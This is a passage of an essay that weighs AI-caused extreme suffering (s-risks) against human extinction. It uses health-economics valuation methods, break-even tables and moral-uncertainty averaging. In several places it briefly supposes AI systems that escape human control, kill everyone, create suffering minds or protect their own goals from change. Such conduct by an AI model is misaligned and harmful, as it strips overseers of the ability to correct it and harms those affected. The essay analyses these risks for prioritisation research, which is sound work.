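The arguments about torture and burning concern how bad an experience is, but most of the numbers in health economics come from what people say they would choose. Daniel Hausman has long argued that people's choices can fail to match how bad an experience is. Preferences depend on everything people care about and on what they believe, so they are a good guide to wellbeing only when people are well informed and are judging what is good for themselves. A woman might accept hours of agony to have a child, and we could learn little from her choice about how intense the agony was.

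Respondents often hold false beliefs, even in careful interviews. In one study that Sampson and colleagues cite, more than 40 percent of respondents did not realise that a time trade-off limited to ten years meant a shorter life for them.

People can also misjudge experiences they have just had. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water, at about 14°C, for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree, which most still found painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended.

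Results like this are a reason to measure experience as it happens. Vinding describes a pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger contacted students at random times and asked whether they would relive the moment just before. On average, they would not have relived 72 percent of these moments. The moments they rejected weren't necessarily bad, since many may have been merely dull, and people can be glad to have had an experience that they don't want again.

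Asking people whether they would rather have been unconscious for the past minute might give a better zero point. Many answers from the same person would show how much of their life falls below zero, but not how far below. If researchers also asked for ratings from 0 to 10, they would face the usual problem of deciding how much worse a 10 is than a 5. To get ratios, they could ask people to choose between short, severe pain and longer, milder pain, as Carvalho and colleagues did with women in labour. That would be another trade-off interview, but respondents would be comparing experiences they had just had, and death would not be one of the options.

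## Weighing AI suffering against extinction with these numbers

Researchers and funders who work on AI risk have to set priorities now, before there is a better measure of extreme suffering. Most put extinction first, while a small group puts s-risks first. They disagree partly about intensity, and a short calculation shows how bad a year of suffering would have to be for s-risks to outrank extinction.

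### The case for putting extinction first

Many people put extinction first because they think it is much more likely than anything worse. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, guesses that the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction". It adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work on s-risks. It lists loss of control over AI as a core problem and s-risks as an emerging priority.

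Recent papers on AI risk mostly put extinction first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) focuses on loss of control because its severity "could go as far as human extinction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes loss of control as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to avoid extinction. It cites the AI Impacts survey, which did not separate extinction from other extremely bad outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks separately, but in an optional note.

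No one appears to have given a numerical probability for s-risks in 2025 or 2026. Estimating one is difficult partly because the answer depends on the definition. If an s-risk only has to involve more suffering than Earth has seen so far, a huge and mostly happy civilisation could qualify, and 80,000 Hours thinks suffering on that scale is quite possible. Futures worse than extinction are a much narrower category. Max Daniel argued in the 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on s-risks, thinks extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people would aim for the good ones, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

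People also put extinction first because they expect it to end a future worth having. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tested this assumption by asking whether the universe would be better with humanity's descendants in it. They first imagined today's world spread across space, with its farmed and wild animals. Their model gave a positive total when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and a negative one when they used the square root of that number. (An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth as much under the first rule and a thousandth as much under the second.)

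Their main argument is therefore about what future people will want. Those people will have powerful tools and will probably use them for things we value or at least don't mind. They seem very unlikely to value exactly what we consider harmful, so the expected value of the future should be positive.

Critics reply that harm can be a side effect of aims we don't object to. A good future may need many things, such as freedom, friendship and contact with reality, while a bad one needs only suffering. If so, a civilisation that is indifferent to both could produce a lot of suffering and little that is good. Critics also reject the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering.

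Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a second argument, which is meant to appeal even to people who expect humanity's future to be bad. If humans die out, an uncontrolled AI or an alien species might settle the same region of space and cause more suffering than humans would have. The critics put this as a condition. Let *p* be the chance that someone else settles the region after human extinction, and let *x* be how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. Human survival then reduces expected suffering only if

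p × x > 1

With a 20 percent chance of other settlers, they would have to be more than five times as bad. Nobody has good estimates of either number.

Both sides see little merit in the popular argument that we should keep humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether the future is worth having. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could make today. DiGiovanni adds that distance could make it very hard for civilisations spread across space to act together.

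The methods used to prevent extinction may matter more than this dispute about the far future. Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that reducing extinction risk could be worthwhile even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same measures also prevent smaller catastrophes whose survivors might build a worse world than ours.

### The case for putting s-risks first

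Gloor calls values "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, acting on them mainly means making bad outcomes less likely. Someone can have such values because they set a high exchange rate between suffering and happiness, or because they expect the future to go badly. Gloor's rough guess is that someone is downside-focused if they consider preventing extreme suffering 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

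That ratio of 100 could correspond to a health value far below −100, because the best happiness that future technology could produce might be far better than a healthy life today. If a year of that happiness were worth ten years in full health, the ratio would put a year of extreme suffering at −1,000 on the health scale.

In one of Gloor's examples, 10 percent of possible futures stay much like the present, and another 10 percent contain suffering across many planets. Turning every future that resembles the present into a paradise would prevent less suffering than lowering the chance of suffering across many planets by one percentage point.

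For someone with these values, AI differs from other extinction risks. A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent humans from spreading suffering through space, but an AI system that killed everyone would still exist and might create suffering minds. Gloor therefore thinks making AI share human aims is probably good on downside-focused views too. The exception is a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed. An AI system told to create as many happy minds as possible, but with a flawed definition of happiness, could do more harm than one whose goals don't involve minds.

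The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes current s-risk research on how training can give language models malicious personas and whether training them on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. Its researchers are also drafting proposals for AI companies on how AI systems could bargain without catastrophic conflict. Taylor and Cook (2025), in *2025 Plans*, expected many promising technical measures against s-risks to go through AI companies and government safety institutes.

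The group was trying to raise $400,000 for 2026, which is tiny by the standards of AI. DiGiovanni argues that in such a neglected field, people are less likely to have already taken the best opportunities. Someone could therefore believe extinction is the larger risk and still think the next dollar would do more good spent on s-risks.

### How bad the suffering would have to be

Suppose that without a catastrophe, people would live in full health, which has a value of 1 per person per year. Extinction replaces that 1 with 0, so each lost year costs 1. Suffering replaces it with some value *u*, so each year costs 1 − *u*. If both catastrophes affect equally many people for equally long, and extinction is *R* times as likely, then suffering has the greater expected cost when

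1 − u > R, so u < 1 − R

If extinction is 100 times as likely as suffering, suffering ranks first only when its value is below −99. The figure of 100 and the values in this table are illustrative. −1 is the lowest answer that the current EQ-5D interview can record, −2.39 is the estimate for the worst state in the Taiwanese study with longer lead times, and −39 was the lowest possible answer in the British interviews before rescaling. The last value, −1,000, represents the kind of long tail that some pain researchers propose.

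| Value of a year of suffering | Cost per person per year | Expected cost relative to extinction, if extinction is 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −2.39 | 3.39 | 0.03 |
| −39 | 40 | 0.4 |
| −1,000 | 1,001 | 10 |

The middle column also gives the break-even ratio of probabilities. At −39, for example, suffering ranks first if extinction is less than 40 times as likely.

With these inputs, extinction ranks first for all three values from interviews. But those values depend heavily on interview design and statistical models. If an analyst uses −1 for the worst suffering, extinction will rank first whenever it is more than twice as likely as that suffering. With disability weights, which stay below 1, suffering can rank first only if it is more likely than extinction.

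### When numbers of people and years matter more

The two catastrophes would probably not affect equally many people for equally long. According to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, if all 7.6 billion people alive when it was written had died the next day, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. The victims of an s-risk might be additional beings, such as digital workers, who would otherwise never have existed. They lose no good life, so the cost of each year is simply −*u*, and suffering ranks first when

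−u > R × (years lost to extinction × their value) / years of suffering

In the first row of the table, ten billion additional beings suffer for a hundred years each, a total of one trillion years, and extinction is 100 times as likely as this outcome. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Suffering ranks first if its value is below |
|---|---|
| Extinction costs 247 billion years in full health | −25 |
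| The lost years would have had a value of 0.5 | −12 |
| The lost years would have had a value of 10 | −247 |
| The suffering lasts one year instead of a hundred | −2,470 |
| Extinction costs 10¹⁶ future lives of 80 years each | −80 million |
| 10²⁵ beings suffer | Almost exactly 0 |

If the value of extreme suffering is somewhere between −1 and −1,000, the ranking in the first three rows depends on the exact value. Extinction ranks first in the next two rows, and suffering ranks first in the last, whatever value we choose from that range. Estimates of how many beings the future might contain differ by far more than this factor of 1,000.

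The two largest populations in the table are Bostrom's estimate of future lives on Earth and the number of unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example. Both depend on a long future, so it would be unfair to include only one. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* emphasises that preventing extinction has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which rests on many assumptions. The same is surely true of preventing vast suffering.

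The quality of the lost future can also reverse the ranking. If that future had a value of 0, losing it would add no harm to the calculation, and any risk of suffering would rank above extinction. If its value were negative, extinction would count as a gain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz and their critics therefore disagree about the future's value, which is an input to this calculation, as well as about an alternative to the calculation.

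The value after human extinction may not be 0 either. For the March 2025 forum vote in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, the organisers defined "our extinction" as the loss of all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. One participant in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* therefore saw AI risk as almost entirely about the value of the future, even if every human dies.

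In the case with equal numbers and durations, suppose an AI system kills everyone and creates as many new minds as there were people, each with a value of −1. The loss from extinction is then 2 per year instead of 1. If extinction is 100 times as likely as the suffering catastrophe, the break-even value for the suffering catastrophe falls from −99 to −199. If the new minds lived fairly well, at 0.5, the break-even value would rise to −49.

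### What does not carry over from health

The zero point on the health scale is based on choices people make about their own deaths. Someone who would rather die than spend ten years in a terrible state can expect their family, their friends and the rest of humanity to live on, but extinction would leave no one. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be tragic but agree less about why. The paper discusses perfectionism, which values human achievement, and conservatism, which gives us reasons to preserve valuable things that already exist. Neither is part of a patient's quality of life, so counting each lost year as a loss of 1 may understate the harm of extinction. However, universal torment would probably end science and art as well, in which case any upward adjustment would apply to both catastrophes.

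Interviews also usually cover ten years or less in a bad state, while some AI catastrophes could last far longer because a powerful system might protect its own goals from change. DiGiovanni uses the term "persistent state" for an outcome that the world stays in for a very long time, or forever. Survey respondents can't tell us whether the millionth year would be worse than the first ten, because the victims have lost all hope, or milder, because they can barely remember anything else.

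A torture victim might get the worst score on all five dimensions of the EQ-5D, but so might a bedridden patient whose nurses are doing everything they can. The questionnaire has no questions about terror, humiliation or a captor who deliberately prolongs the pain. Its questions about walking and washing don't apply to a mind that exists only as software.

Methods based on choices can also give wrong results for artificial minds. Gloor imagines engineers who build beings that always prefer to stay conscious, even while feeling nothing but agony. In a trade-off interview, those beings would refuse to give up any time, and the interviewer would record a value of 1. Human preferences have a weaker version of this problem, since evolution favours creatures that want to go on living.

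The unit of time is also uncertain. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain could experience a thousand years in one calendar year, or it might feel nothing. If we put the chance that such minds can suffer at 5 percent, the expected suffering is a twentieth of what it would be if we were certain they could. That reduction is small compared with some of the changes in the last table, so people who expect very large numbers of digital minds may still be concerned about their suffering even if they doubt that such minds are conscious.

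### Comparing projects without an agreed exchange rate

Analysts can report the two kinds of harm separately, as the Welfare Footprint researchers do with levels of pain. Nobody seems to report AI risks this way yet. Suppose three projects would have these expected effects:

| Project | Years of good life saved from extinction | Years of extreme suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 1 million |
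| B | 60 million | 0.5 million |
| C | 20 million | 2 million |

Project A is better than B on both counts, so we can reject B without knowing how bad extreme suffering is. To choose between A and C, let *k* be the number of years of good life that matter as much as one year of extreme suffering. In millions of years of good life, A is worth 100 + *k* and C is worth 20 + 2*k*. C is better when *k* is above 80, so a funder can choose between them without knowing the exact value of *k*.

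Separate figures still require a threshold for extreme suffering, and the table leaves out anything just below it. They also leave A and C unranked for anyone who has no opinion about *k*. But they keep the judgement about intensity visible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the usual alternative of multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its average loss. That formula requires a single number for the loss, and readers cannot tell how much of the result comes from a guess about *k*.

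Using a range for *k* can show how much the guess matters. If *k* is between 100 and 1,000, every value in the range favours C. If it is between 1 and 1,000, the answer is open, and replacing the range with its midpoint would hide that. The ordinary average of 1 and 1,000 is about 500, which favours C, but their geometric mean, the midpoint when we count in multiples, is about 32, which favours A.

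Some decisions may not require a choice between the two risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests asking which interventions stay effective across plausible conditions. People with opposite priorities already recommend some of the same measures. Rendall and colleagues, who worry about human survival, want the United States to cooperate on AI safety and avoid provoking a race. DiGiovanni includes coordination between AI companies among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks. Gloor expects wide agreement on building AI systems that people can correct and on gaining time to find mistakes.

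This approach works less well for research on making AI share human values, because a near miss could lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of extreme suffering. In the table above, such a project would have a negative number in the last column, and its ranking would again depend on *k*. The Center on Long-Term Risk devotes part of its research to when its own proposals could backfire.

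### Averaging over moral views

A person who is unsure how much weight suffering deserves could give each view a probability and take the average. DiGiovanni notes that this kind of reasoning may favour work on s-risks even for people who doubt suffering-focused ethics, because most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad and disagree about what is good. But extreme views can take over the average. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that *k* is 1, gives a 9 percent chance to 100, and gives a 1 percent chance to one million. The average is

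0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,010

The view with a 1 percent chance accounts for 99.9 percent of the total, and project C ranks first by a wide margin. If the person assigns any nonzero probability to a view on which extreme suffering has lexical priority, *k* is infinite on that view, and so is the average.

A view about extinction can dominate the estimate in the same way, even if it is given a low probability. The 10¹⁶ future lives, at 80 years each, contain about 3.2 million times as many years as living people would lose. If someone who counts only living people came to give a 1 percent chance to the view that all those future lives count too, their expected loss from extinction would grow by a factor of more than 30,000.

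The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The calculation above assumes that a year of good life is equally important on every view, and lets the importance of suffering vary. We could instead assume that a year of extreme suffering is equally important on every view. A year of good life would then be 1, 0.01 or 0.000001 times as important, depending on the view, and the average would be about 0.9. Dividing 1 by this average gives an exchange rate *k* of about 1.1 instead of 10,010, so project A wins. The person's confidence in each view and the ratio each view assigns are the same in both calculations.

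The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed variance voting, which stops views with large numbers from dominating by rescaling each view's scores to have the same spread across the available options. When the only options are A and C, this amounts to a vote weighted by confidence. The view on which *k* is 1 favours A and the other two favour C, so A wins by 90 percent to 10. The result no longer depends on the unit, but it also ignores how much is at stake on each view, so anyone who thinks the stakes should count will not accept it. A lexical view causes a further problem, because there is no finite spread to rescale when one option is infinitely better than another.

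Another proposal is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain over what to do, so they need to know only how their view ranks the outcomes and which compromises they would accept. If some delegates cared only about preventing extreme suffering, they could give up their votes on everything else for a share of the budget to spend on s-risks. They could not take the whole budget just by calling the suffering infinitely bad.
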